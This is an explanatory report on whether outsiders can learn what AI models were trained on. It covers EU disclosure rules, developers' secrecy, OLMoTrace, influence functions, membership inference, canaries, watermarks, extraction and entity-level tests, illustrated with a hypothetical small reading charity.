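The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The deadline seems to have prompted some disclosure. Early in the year, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* found no summaries for Gemini, Claude or OpenAI's GPT models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days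 before enforcement began.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the office asked more than 30 companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, and that the Commission contacted developers that had not published a summary. It matters more to the trust whether the Commission will accept a list of categories where its form asks for domain names. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

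Like Company, a Hungarian press publisher, has already faced the consequences of not knowing what a model was trained on. It sued Google, alleging that Gemini was trained on its articles and then reproduced their content. The disputed content concerns bringing dolphins to Lake Balaton, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company*. The case went to the EU's Court of Justice, where an advocate general gives a non-binding opinion before the judges rule.

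*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) found no support for the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. Partly for that reason, Szpunar advised the court not to answer the questions on training. But he accepted that the chatbot had presumably used the articles when answering users' questions. The difference makes sense because a chatbot that retrieves an article can link to it or closely follow its wording, whereas training usually leaves a publisher with no evidence to cite.

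### Why developers withhold the details

Developers' main public argument against disclosure is that their choice of data is a trade secret. According to Popular AI, xAI told the appeals court that competitors could use even an incomplete description of its data sources to work out which data to gather. The Commission took this concern into account when it designed the form. For example, developers have to say whether they licensed data commercially, but not from whom.

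The strength of this argument depends on what the developer would have to reveal. A ranking of the domains a company used most could save a competitor a lot of experimentation, but telling one small charity whether its website is in the corpus would reveal almost nothing about how the company chooses data.

Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that copyright litigation has also given developers an incentive to be opaque. The risk of litigation explains secrecy about individual websites better than trade secrets do, because confirming that a rightsholder's work is in the corpus could help that rightsholder sue. AIAL found that developers' summaries mentioned none of the data sources involved in current lawsuits over AI training.

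In December 2025 an OpenAI representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data. Wu (2025) reports in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* that the representative pointed instead to growing collaboration with copyright holders, such as OpenAI's contract with The Associated Press. Such collaboration is unlikely to help the Tarnbeck Reading Trust, because OpenAI will probably never approach it about a licence.

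Security and privacy are better reasons for keeping a whole corpus private than for keeping a list of its domains private. Someone who knew exactly which pages a developer collected, and when, could try to plant misleading text on them. A searchable corpus can also expose personal information. But a list of the biggest domains would add little to the risk of planted text, because people can already guess that developers crawl Wikipedia and large forums.

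The Commission argues that transparency helps rightsholders and individuals enforce their rights, helps researchers study a model's limitations, and helps companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a brief that supports California's law on the grounds that large technology companies control access to information about how their systems work and that transparency laws can weaken this control.

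Researchers at two California universities requested their own personal data from OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft under the state's privacy law. None of the replies addressed their specific request about AI training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*. The law protects individuals, so a charity could not make such a request on its own behalf.

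Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index assesses how open AI developers are. Orr reports that its December 2025 edition also found the composition of training data to be still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems, particularly how developers acquire the data and what its characteristics are.

### Would a full list be enough?

Orr thinks that even a detailed list of a dataset's contents would not hold developers to account, because it would not explain why they included some material and left out the rest. Developers make many decisions before training, some of them improvised. When they document a dataset afterwards, they tend to describe a tidy process, so readers cannot see where someone could have chosen differently.

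Orr gives crawling as one example. Outsiders do not know how the crawlers of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discover pages or decide which to collect first. Orr cites research on other crawlers which suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites run by institutions.

If OpenAI published a complete list of domains and the trust's was missing, the list would not show why. GPTBot might never have found the site because few other sites link to it. It might have collected the pages and a quality filter removed them, or OpenAI might have deliberately left out very small sites. The trust's response could depend on the reason. For example, if the problem was a lack of links, it might ask local schools to link to its site.

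This is a good argument for disclosing more than a list, but not against disclosing one. Orr is interested in accountability, whereas the trust may only want to know whether its pages are in the corpus. A list of contents is enough for that, even without the reasons behind it. Without a list, it would also be hard to notice that a crawler or filter handles small charities' pages badly.

### OLMoTrace: searching trillions of tokens

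Some developers publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases the data for its OLMo models and has built a tool that searches all of it for word-for-word matches with a model's reply. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) explains how the tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

Reading through that much text for every reply would take far too long, so the tool relies on an index that the researchers prepared in advance. Imagine copying out the corpus once from each of its tokens to the end, then sorting all these copies alphabetically. Every passage that begins with "The space needle was built" would then be in the same part of the list. (The real index stores only the starting positions, not trillions of copies.)

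To find the longest match starting at a given word of the reply, the tool works out where the text from that word onward would go in the sorted list. The longest match must be one of the two entries next to that position, just as the dictionary entry that shares the most opening letters with a made-up word is next to where that word would go. Each step of the lookup halves the part of the list left to search, so it takes only about 40 steps.

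In one of the researchers' examples, OLMo wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," in a reply. OLMoTrace processes such a reply in five steps:

1. It finds the longest passages in the reply that also appear word for word in the training data. A passage can't continue past the end of a sentence. Here, the words about the Space Needle are one such passage.
2. It keeps the most distinctive passages, and the number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the reply. For a reply of 458 tokens, the average in one test, that is 23 passages.
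3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each passage. It found ten for the Space Needle passage.
4. It merges passages that overlap, and combines excerpts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the user's question and the whole reply.

The user can then open a document, read the surrounding text and, for most pretraining documents, find the address of the original web page. In the test, the first three steps were the slowest part of this process and took an average of 4.46 seconds.

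To judge how distinctive a passage is, the tool multiplies together the frequencies of its tokens in the training data, and the lowest results win. With invented frequencies, a passage of five common tokens, each making up 1 in 100 tokens of the corpus, scores:

(1/100)⁵ = 1 in 10 billion

A passage of three rare tokens, each making up one in a million, scores:

(1/1,000,000)³ = 1 in a billion billion

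The tool would keep the rare passage first, even though it is shorter. This suits organisations with unusual names. "Tarnbeck Reading Trust" would rank well above "sends volunteers into primary schools".

### What a match can and cannot establish

If OLMoTrace found the trust's name in a document, the trust would know that the document was in the corpus, which is far more than it could learn from any of the summaries. It could also search the same kind of index for its name without waiting for the name to appear in the model's output, but *LMEnt* notes that many relevant passages do not use an organisation's full name.

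A match does not show that the document caused the reply, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading it that way. Many other pages probably give the Space Needle's history in different words, so OLMo might well have produced the same sentence without the ten matching documents in its training data. Some matches are also off topic, and GPT-4o, which the researchers used as a judge, considered only 63.3% of the top-ranked documents relevant.

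The tool can also miss the document from which the model learned a fact. Suppose OLMo writes that "the Tarnbeck Reading Trust started in 1998", and one page in the corpus has "Since 1998, the Tarnbeck Reading Trust has helped children to read". OLMoTrace could find this page by matching the name, but not the date. If another page has only "the charity has been running since 1998", the tool would find no match worth showing, even if the model had learned the date from that page. The words "started in 1998" might instead match pages about a software company and a brass band.

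Searching for similar passages instead of identical ones can help. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for computer code, where renaming variables is enough to defeat an exact match. The system picks the 100 most similar pieces of code from a collection, then compares them in detail. On altered code, it did up to 5.4% better than a standard plagiarism detector when given at least 60 tokens. The researchers tested it only on code, in a search space of 100,000 pieces, and they caution that finding a similar source does not prove the model memorised it.

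OLMoTrace supports only three OLMo models, so the trust cannot use it to learn anything about ChatGPT. But any developer could run the tool on its own corpus. OpenAI could in principle let organisations search its corpus for their names without releasing it for download. It would have to limit what the search displayed, since Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace can make copyrighted, personal and toxic material easier to find.

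### Estimating whether a page affected the answer

A developer could find out whether a page affected an answer by removing the page, retraining the model and comparing the results. Kandpal and colleagues did something similar when they deleted the relevant documents for a whole sample of questions and trained a second model. Testing each page separately would take one training run per page, and probably several, because results also vary by chance between runs.

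Influence functions are a way to estimate the result without retraining. They use gradients, which are lists of numbers that describe how a small change to each weight would affect the loss on a given text. In its usual form, the estimate is:

influence of a page on an answer ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ gₚ

Here gₐ is the gradient for the answer, gₚ is the gradient for the page, and H describes how the gradients change as the weights move. The score is high if training on the page moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more probable.

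A toy model with two weights shows the idea, if we leave out H. Say the gradient for the answer "1998" is (2, 1). The gradient for the trust's history page is (3, 1), and the gradient for a recipe is (1, −2). The scores are:

- history page: 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7
- recipe: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0

So the history page made "1998" more probable and the recipe had no effect.

A real model has billions of weights, so this takes a huge amount of computation and storage. For the largest OLMo 2 model, with 32 billion weights, H would have about 10²¹ entries, so researchers can only approximate it. They also need a gradient for every document. Calculating one takes about as much computation as training on the document, so scoring the whole corpus would take about as much as another pass of training over it. Saving the gradients for later questions would require storing about 10²⁰ numbers.

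| Method | What it measures | Cost with trillions of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the page | The actual effect of removing it | At least one full training run per page |
| Influence function | An estimate of that effect | Roughly one more pass over the corpus to score every page |
| OLMoTrace | Shared wording | About 4.5 seconds per reply, once the index exists |

Liu and colleagues say that influence functions are effective on a small scale but intractable for training data of this size, so they matched text instead. A developer could greatly reduce the computation by scoring only a shortlist of documents, perhaps those returned by a text search, but any page the search missed would not be scored.

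Even a perfect estimate could mislead the trust. If twenty pages give the year the trust started, removing any one of them might hardly change the model's answer, so each would get a low score although the model learned the year from them together. The formula also produces a score for any text, including pages the developer never collected, so someone still has to search the corpus to find out whether a page was in it.

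## Can outsiders find out whether an organisation was in the training data?

If OpenAI never answers the Tarnbeck Reading Trust's questions and no disclosure law requires it to, the trust can only test the finished model, because it can't search the corpus. Researchers have several methods for inferring from a model's behaviour whether particular text was in its corpus. Most of these test for a known piece of text, such as the trust's history page, but a method from 2026 tests for an organisation as a whole.

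### How membership inference works

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given text was in a model's training corpus. Researchers call text that was in the corpus a member. The simplest test uses the loss, which is lower when the model predicts the text better. Training on the organisation's history page slightly lowers the model's loss on that page, so a tester could calculate the average loss per token and call the page a member if it is below some threshold.

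The true-positive rate is the share of members that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it flags. If a test flags 30 of 100 members and 1 of 100 non-members, the rates are 30% and 1%. Lowering the score threshold for flagging would raise both. For these tests, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 again means chance performance.

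Loss alone is a poor guide because some text is easy to predict even if the model wasn't trained on it. If the history page consists mostly of stock phrases about volunteers and communities, its loss will be low either way. One test, Zlib, corrects for this by comparing the loss with the text's compressed file size. Other tests compare the loss with that of a reference model, ideally one trained the same way but without the page.

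In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 tests of whether a text was in the training data of OLMo 2, whose public corpus let them check the answers. They matched texts from inside and outside the corpus for quality, date and vocabulary where they could, and rejected outside texts that shared much wording with the corpus. The best tests had an average AUROC of only 0.68. Zlib, one of these, averaged 0.59 on pretraining text. Curated maths problems were much easier to detect than other text.

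When Shi and colleagues deliberately used dissimilar members and non-members, AUROCs shifted by up to 0.42. A test can therefore look excellent because its members are all old articles and its non-members are all new ones.

### What one exposure does to a model

These low scores could mean that the tests are bad, or that training on a page once hardly changes the model. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, separated the two explanations by repeating part of the training of OLMo 2's 1-billion-parameter model. They paired 7,814 sets of two documents, matched for source, length and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random, into the training data. They used the Allen Institute's released model for comparison, since it had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the inserted documents.

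The main results concern 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. On average, one exposure raised the log-probability of each token by 0.0221 more for the inserted document than for its partner, which makes each token about 2% more probable (e^0.0221 ≈ 1.022). The change is real, but documents vary so much that it rarely shows whether a particular one was in the training data. With the twin as the reference model, the test had an AUROC of 0.767 and detected 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A more refined score, with a separate threshold for each source of text, detected 31.4%.

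No outsider has a twin of ChatGPT. Tests without any reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance in the same experiment.

Banaei and colleagues also found that the model got better at predicting scientific papers they had never inserted, presumably because they had inserted many others. The log-probability of the papers they had left out rose by 0.0421 per token, almost twice the effect of inserting a particular paper. Similarly, a model might predict the trust's history page unusually well because it had trained on the websites of other reading charities.

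Repetition makes documents much easier to detect. When papers were inserted several times, the test began to catch most of them at a 1% false-positive rate somewhere between four and eight exposures. Later training makes detection harder, because documents inserted early in the run kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. Post-training reduced the effect less, leaving 89% of the average effect.

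Testing a collection of documents is much easier than testing a single one, because the variation averages out across documents. Thirteen matched pairs were enough to give an 80% chance of detecting that the collection had been in training, at the usual 5% significance level. The test needed 14 pairs with a reference model that outsiders could train by following the published recipe, and 87 with an earlier released version of the model.

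The trust's pages may be too short for the first two methods, although their number, perhaps twenty, seems sufficient. The inserted documents averaged about 5,400 tokens per copy, while the trust's history page has 400, and shorter pages presumably provide less evidence. The trust would also need a similar page outside the corpus for each page it has published, and a close reference model. It can't get such a model for a commercial chatbot because the developer does not publish the training recipe.

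### Why the false-positive rate is unknown

If the trust ran a membership test on ChatGPT anyway and took a positive result to court, OpenAI's lawyers would ask how often the test gives a positive result for pages that were not in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody outside the company can answer this for a commercial model, so the test is not proof.

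Measuring the false-positive rate properly would require training the same model many times without the page and counting how often the test still flagged the page. Outsiders can't do this because they don't know the rest of the corpus or the exact training procedure, and they couldn't afford the training runs. Testers therefore use substitutes, and Zhang and colleagues find a flaw in each.

The most common substitute is text published after the model's training data ended, which cannot be in the corpus. But new pages also differ from old ones in content. If the trust compared its 2015 annual report with its 2026 report, the model might predict the older one better just because it mentions events covered elsewhere in the training data.

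A tester can reduce this problem by comparing pages from just before and just after the cutoff date, but this comparison leaves out nearly everything the trust has published. It may also test the wrong pages, since a developer with an official cutoff of April might have last collected the trust's site the previous year. The cutoff may also be inexact, because some developers add later data.

Another test compares how well a model predicts a published text and its unpublished drafts. Final versions usually differ from drafts in quality, but Zhang and colleagues show that the comparison would be flawed even if they did not. They imagine that J.K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on no text from the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version more easily. After publication, Wikipedia, reviews and fan sites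 all used that name, and the model could have learned it from them.

This matters for the trust because others reuse its wording. If the local newspaper copied two paragraphs from the history page, a model trained on the newspaper's article could predict the history page easily without having trained on it.

Testing on other documents, however well matched, can also give a misleading false-positive rate, because a model might happen to do well on one particular page. In an example from the paper, the text in dispute was not in the training data but gets a suspiciously low loss in half of training runs, while every other text outside the training data gets a high loss. Testing a thousand of those other texts would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, although the rate for the text in dispute is 50%.

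These arguments concern proof, which the trust may not need. A test that is wrong one time in ten would still be useful to a charity that was only curious. But the trust would need to know that the error rate was about one in ten, and the same arguments make even a rough estimate of that rate hard to rely on.

### GPT-4o and O'Reilly's books

*Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) is the best-known recent attempt to test a commercial model in this way. It tested whether OpenAI's models recognised the paywalled parts of books from O'Reilly Media, a programming and technology publisher that makes part of each book free to read online.

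Researchers divided 34 books into 13,962 paragraphs and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase each paragraph three times. They then asked an OpenAI model to pick the original from the four versions, using all 24 possible orders so that a tendency to pick option A could not affect the result. GPT-4o picked the original 78% of the time even for books published after its training data ended, compared with 25% for guessing. It can therefore often tell human writing from a paraphrase without having trained on either.

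The researchers therefore compared GPT-4o's results on older and newer books. On paywalled text, the AUROC was 0.82, meaning that the model usually did better on the older books, which could have been in its training data. On free text, the AUROC was 0.64. An earlier model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, scored 0.54 on paywalled text. Rosenblat and colleagues conclude that OpenAI probably trained GPT-4o on paywalled O'Reilly books, and note that all the books they tested were in LibGen, a pirate library.

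The study tested many paragraphs, but its main scores compare whole books, which makes the evidence thinner. According to the list of books, GPT-4o's score rests on 19 older books and only five newer ones. GPT-4o did better on the older book in about 78 of the 95 possible pairings of an older book with a newer one. The 95% interval for the score is 0.60 to 0.96 for the paywalled text and 0.36 to 0.93 for the free text. These intervals overlap heavily, so the study does not establish that GPT-4o knew the paywalled text better.

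The comparison also uses dates, which Zhang and colleagues warn against. As a check, the researchers tested GPT-4o mini, a smaller model with the same cutoff. It scored 0.56 on the paywalled text, close to chance. They argue that if changes in language over time had caused GPT-4o's result, the smaller model should have shown the effect too. This is some evidence against that explanation, but a smaller model may also be less sensitive to such changes. The researchers themselves suggest that it may remember less text.

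The researchers have an interest in the result. One of them, Tim O'Reilly, founded the publisher, and the O'Reilly Foundation helped fund the study. They also argue in the paper for a market in which AI developers pay for such content. The researchers call their finding preliminary. Their interest doesn't make it wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the test with more books.

Even a conclusive result would cover only text published by the organisation itself. It would show that OpenAI had trained on O'Reilly Media's publications, but not how much of other people's writing about the company was in the corpus, or whether that writing was favourable to its books.

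### Planting a code in advance

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof, two of which require preparation. The first involves planting a canary, a random string whose only purpose is to be detected later.

The trust could generate a random nine-digit number and hide it in the code of its history page, where visitors won't see it but a crawler may collect it. After the next ChatGPT model comes out, a tester generates 999 other random numbers and measures the model's loss on each of the 1,000 in the context of the page. If the model has not trained on the page, the real number is no different from the others, and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the lowest loss. In general, if the tester accepts any of the best k places among N candidates as a positive result, then:

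false-positive rate ≤ k / N

Nobody has to retrain a model, because the trust chose the number at random. The number also has to be meaningless, because other websites would repeat something like the trust's phone number.

The same idea could work with ordinary text. The trust could write two versions of each new page, toss a coin to decide which to publish, and keep the other private. If the published versions had no influence on the model, it would favour them in about half the pairs, and the chance of it favouring them in all of seven pairs would be 1 in 128. But other people quote ordinary text, so unless the pages were too dull to quote, the model could have learned the published versions from quotations, as with Harry Potter.

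A canary's main weakness is that the model may not learn it. Banaei and colleagues found that one exposure changes little, so the trust should at least put the same number on all its pages. Even then, a negative result would be only weak evidence that the pages were not in the training data. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It cannot detect anything a developer collected before the trust planted the number, or test for the newspaper's articles or the inspection reports, because the trust can't plant numbers in those.

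The second kind of proof is a watermark. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, then writes or rewrites the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on enough of this text learns the same preference. In one example, a passage contains 28 green tokens when chance would produce about 9. The probability of this happening by chance is about 7 in 100 trillion.

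According to Zhang and colleagues, testers can detect a watermark when as little as 5% of the training text carries it. For a pretraining mix the size of Olmo 3's, 5% would be nearly 300 billion tokens, while the trust's whole website might have 8,000. A watermark could help a company that suspects a rival of training on its model's output, but it would not help a small charity.

### When a model reproduces the text

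The third kind of proof is extraction, getting a model to reproduce training text word for word. It needs no preparation. With search off, a tester could give the chatbot the first sentence of the history page and see whether it continues with the rest.

The argument for extraction is that a long passage has a huge number of plausible alternatives. If the tester tries P prompts, and U continuations would have been about equally plausible, then:

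false-positive rate ≈ P / U or less

With 100 prompts and a billion equally plausible continuations, a model that never saw a passage has at most about a 1 in 10 million chance of reproducing it. For the continuation of "1 2 3 4", the chance could be close to 100%, because there is only one obvious answer. This is why long and unusual passages are better evidence, but the calculation can't give an exact rate for a real page, because nobody can count the plausible continuations and they are not equally likely. Three sentences about the church hall where the trust held its first meeting would be good evidence, unlike a generic sentence such as "Our volunteers make a real difference to children's lives".

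Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this reasoning in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every document and counted the 50-token passage as completed if the model produced the next 25 exactly. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 passages. The researchers deleted all of these passages from the training data and trained a new model from scratch.

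Across model sizes, the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages. The researchers had deleted only exact copies of the 50 tokens. When they deleted any text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models completed only about 1% of the passages, mostly predictable ones such as counting in Roman numerals.

They then searched the training data for near-copies of some of the passages that had survived the exact deletion, and found them for every passage they checked. This also fits the result of Bordt and Pawelczyk, whose model could complete most of the passages they had removed.

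So extraction remains good evidence that the corpus contained the words, or something very close to them, but it is weaker evidence that the developer collected a particular page. If ChatGPT recited three paragraphs of the trust's history, it could have learned them from the trust's site, a charity directory that had copied them, or a press release with one sentence changed. The source may not matter to a charity that wants to know whether its own account of itself influenced the model, but it matters a great deal to one that wants to show that OpenAI ignored an instruction to keep its crawler away.

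Failing to extract a page is much weaker evidence. The 1.6-billion-parameter model had trained on every document in the experiment. If those documents averaged 1,000 tokens, there were about 34 million of them, and the model completed the openings of fewer than one in 200. Larger models memorise more, but a page that appeared once in the training data would probably still be impossible to extract.

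Liu and colleagues also showed how someone could teach a model a text without giving it the intact text. They took recent articles and posts that the models could not have trained on, created up to 2,000 damaged copies of each, and trained existing models further on the copies. In one version, they replaced about half of the tokens in each copy with random ones, different in every copy. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the original word for word. A dishonest developer could do this and truthfully report that no long run of words from the article was in its training data.

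Extraction usually requires a model to have memorised a long passage. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a less demanding test, which removes the words in a passage that are hardest to predict and asks the model to fill them in. If the history page says that the trust's founder kept the first books in a disused signal box, a tester could remove "signal box". A correct answer would be much more informative than correctly filling in "volunteers" or "children", which are easier to guess. The method needs only the model's replies, so it works on commercial models such as GPT-4. The researchers used it to identify many memorised texts.

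Like a recited paragraph, a filled gap doesn't show which source the model learned from. If the local newspaper also mentioned the signal box, the model may have learned about it there. That doesn't matter if the question is only whether the corpus contained anything about the trust.

### Planting text to mislead the test

All these tests assume that nobody is trying to manipulate the results. But anyone can put text on the web, and *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) showed that planted text can make membership tests give the wrong answer.

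To make a non-member look like a member, the software starts with text close to the target and replaces one token at a time until the text no longer counts as a match. It chooses replacements that keep the model's internal activity similar, so that training on the altered text still makes the target easier to predict. To make a member look like a non-member, it starts with unrelated text, changes it until it just counts as a match, and puts it in place of the genuine copy.

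The researchers trained Pythia models further on about 100,000 ordinary passages and 500 that they planned to test for. One altered text per member and ten per non-member were enough to lower the best membership test's AUROC from 0.647 to 0.089 on one dataset, when a match meant sharing seven consecutive tokens. That is worse than chance, which is 0.5, because the test ranks non-members above members about nine times out of ten.

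Testing a whole collection did not help. Before the attack, a collection test correctly gave a p-value of 0.007 for the members and 0.952 for the non-members. The attack reversed the result, giving 0.999 for the members and less than 0.001 for the non-members.

Half of this result depends on a generous definition. A text that shares only seven tokens with the history page is hardly the same text, so a test can reasonably miss it. The false positives are more worrying. Mangaokar and colleagues imagine an author who plants altered text on the web and then sues a developer that had carefully excluded the author's novels. If courts accepted membership tests as evidence, people would have a reason to plant such text.

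The experiments cover only further training on a fairly small dataset. The researchers did not test pretraining because of the cost. In pretraining, ten planted texts would be a tiny part of trillions of tokens, and filters might remove text with odd tokens. An attacker would probably need many more copies, and nobody has much reason to do that to a charity with four staff.

### Testing for an organisation

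The methods so far require a piece of text to test. The trust wants to know whether the corpus contained anything about it at all, including articles the trust has never seen. In *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, Zhu and Yang (2026) designed a test for this, which they call entity-level membership inference and which needs only the model's replies.

Zhu and Yang assume that a model that has learned about an organisation will describe it in much the same way however the question changes, while a model that hasn't will invent something different each time. Semantic entropy relies on a similar idea but keeps the question the same, whereas Zhu and Yang vary the question and add clues. For the trust, a prompt might contain its name, a list of clues such as "Tarnbeck; Joan Pellow; 1998", and then the question "What is the Tarnbeck Reading Trust?" In their experiments, each prompt had up to 25 clues for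 an organisation and up to 20 for a person.

They took the five ways of varying the prompt from techniques that police and intelligence officers use in interviews:

| Strategy | What changes between prompts | Inspiration |
|---|---|---|
| Multirole | The temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is | Interviewing several witnesses separately |
| Repeated | The order of the clues | Asking a witness to recall events in a different order |
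| Multiangle | Which clues appear, chosen at random | Asking about an event from different perspectives |
| Gradual | The number of clues, starting with none and adding one at a time | Revealing evidence late in an interview |
| Misleading | One clue at a time, replaced with an unrelated one | Presenting false evidence |

The first three strategies use 14 prompts per name. Software turns each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculates how similar the replies are. The repeated and multiangle strategies compare every pair of replies, which gives 91 similarity scores for each name. The gradual strategy compares each reply with the one before it. A simple classifier, trained on names already known to be in the corpus or absent from it, uses the scores to predict whether a name was in the corpus, without checking whether the replies are true.

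To train and test the classifier, Zhu and Yang needed names that were in a corpus and names that were not. They used OpenLLaMA-7B, an open model trained on the public dataset RedPajama. They picked the names of 1,000 people and 1,000 organisations whose Wikipedia pages are in that dataset. They then made another 1,000 names of each kind by splicing the first half of one real name to the second half of another. For example, "Halden Mining Company" and "Northern Youth Orchestra" (both invented here) would give "Halden Youth Orchestra". They trained the classifiers on 80% of the names and tested them on the remaining 200 real and 200 spliced names of each kind.

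Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of real names the test gets right and the share of spliced names it gets right, so guessing scores 50%. The researchers tried four classifiers with each strategy, and the table gives the best result in each case:

| Strategy | Balanced accuracy, people | Balanced accuracy, organisations | Real organisations detected at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
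| Multirole | 91.5% | 83.8% | 26.5% |
| Repeated | 93.0% | 82.8% | 5.0% |
| Multiangle | 91.3% | 83.0% | 10.5% |
| Gradual | 83.0% | 77.5% | 6.5% |
| Misleading | 88.5% | 73.3% | 16.0% |

The test worked less well for organisations than for people under every strategy. The difference was even larger at a 1% false positive rate, where the best result for people was 72.5%. Zhu and Yang suggest that writing about a person tends to be concentrated in biographies, while writing about an organisation is scattered across sources such as financial reports and news stories. They did not test this explanation. If it is right, the test would probably work even less well for most organisations, because writing about them is more scattered than writing about the organisations in the study, which all had Wikipedia pages.

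The figure of 26.5% is rather uncertain. A false-positive rate of 1% is only two of the 200 spliced names, so a few unusual names can move the threshold a long way. With the same strategy, the other three classifiers detected between 16.0% and 26.0% of real organisations. An older method, adapted from tests on individual texts, detected 19.0%, which is better than four of the five new strategies.

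### What a positive result would mean

Suppose that someone runs the multirole test on 1,000 organisations and gets the rates from the experiment. How much a positive result means depends on how many of the 1,000 were in the corpus to begin with. If 500 were, the test detects 26.5% of them, or about 132, and wrongly flags 1% of the other 500, or 5. If only 50 were, it detects about 13 and wrongly flags 9 or 10 of the other 950. A looser threshold, with a false-positive rate of 10%, detected 77% of real organisations in the experiment, and gives a different trade-off:

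| Organisations in the corpus | False-positive rate | Correctly detected | False alarms | Share of positive results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 of 1,000 | 1% | 132 | 5 | 96% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 1% | 13 | 9 or 10 | 58% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 10% | 385 | 50 | 89% |
| 50 of 1,000 | 10% | 38 or 39 | 95 | 29% |

Nobody outside the developer knows which pair of rows applies. Nearly all famous companies would be in the corpus, so the test would be unnecessary for them. The share of four-person charities that are in the corpus could be high or low, depending on how the developer crawled and filtered the web.

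The results for small charities would probably be worse than those in the table. All the real organisations in the experiment had a Wikipedia page, and a model is likely to have learned more about them than about a charity with a few web pages. If 50 of 1,000 small charities were in the corpus and the test detected only 5% of those 50, it would correctly flag two or three and wrongly flag 9 or 10 others, so about four out of five positive results would be wrong.

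A negative result is only weak evidence that an organisation is absent from the corpus. At the strict threshold, if 500 of the 1,000 organisations are in the corpus, the test misses about 368 of them and correctly gives a negative result for 495 of the other 500. An organisation that tests negative therefore still has a 43% chance of being in the corpus, down from 50% before the test.

A positive result at the strict threshold multiplies the odds by 26.5, close to the factor of 25 estimated earlier for a correct answer from a nanochat model. This suggests that the trust might learn as much by asking a few hard questions with known answers as by running 14 prompts through a classifier, though the comparison is loose because the models and questions differ.

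### Do the clues give the answer away?

The experiment has a more basic problem. The clues for each real organisation all came from its own Wikipedia page, while those for each spliced name came from up to 25 pages picked at random. The real and spliced names therefore differ both in whether the corpus contained the name and in whether the prompt made sense.

Suppose a model has learned nothing about the Tarnbeck Reading Trust, and a tester gives it clues from the trust's history page, such as the name of the town, three primary schools, the founder and the county library service. The model could work out that the trust is a local charity that helps schoolchildren to read. It would probably give much the same answer if the clues were reordered or half of them were missing. Now suppose the clues for "Halden Youth Orchestra" are Mozambique, a 1970s footballer, a brand of tractor and a Polish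 river. The answer might change completely depending on which clue came first. The classifier would then label the trust a member and the orchestra a non-member because of the clues, regardless of what was in the corpus.

When Zhu and Yang tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, it sometimes replied to the spliced names that the list seemed to be "a random assortment of names and dates". The model was evidently responding to the lack of connection between the clues, which suggests that the clues might explain part of the main result. Zhu and Yang do not discuss this possibility. They treat the replies as a complication because the similarity between them makes the answers about spliced names look more consistent.

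Another result fits both explanations. The test generally worked better with more clues. Zhu and Yang attribute this to the clues activating what the model has learned, but more clues would also make it easier to work out what kind of organisation a coherent list describes, and harder to make sense of an incoherent one.

Splicing creates another problem, mostly with people, because joining one person's first name to another's surname often produces a real person's name. The researchers searched the public parts of the dataset for pages that contained both the spliced name and its clues, and found none when they used five clues. That search would miss a page about a real person who has the spliced name but whose life doesn't match the clues, so some names labelled as absent from the corpus may have been in it.

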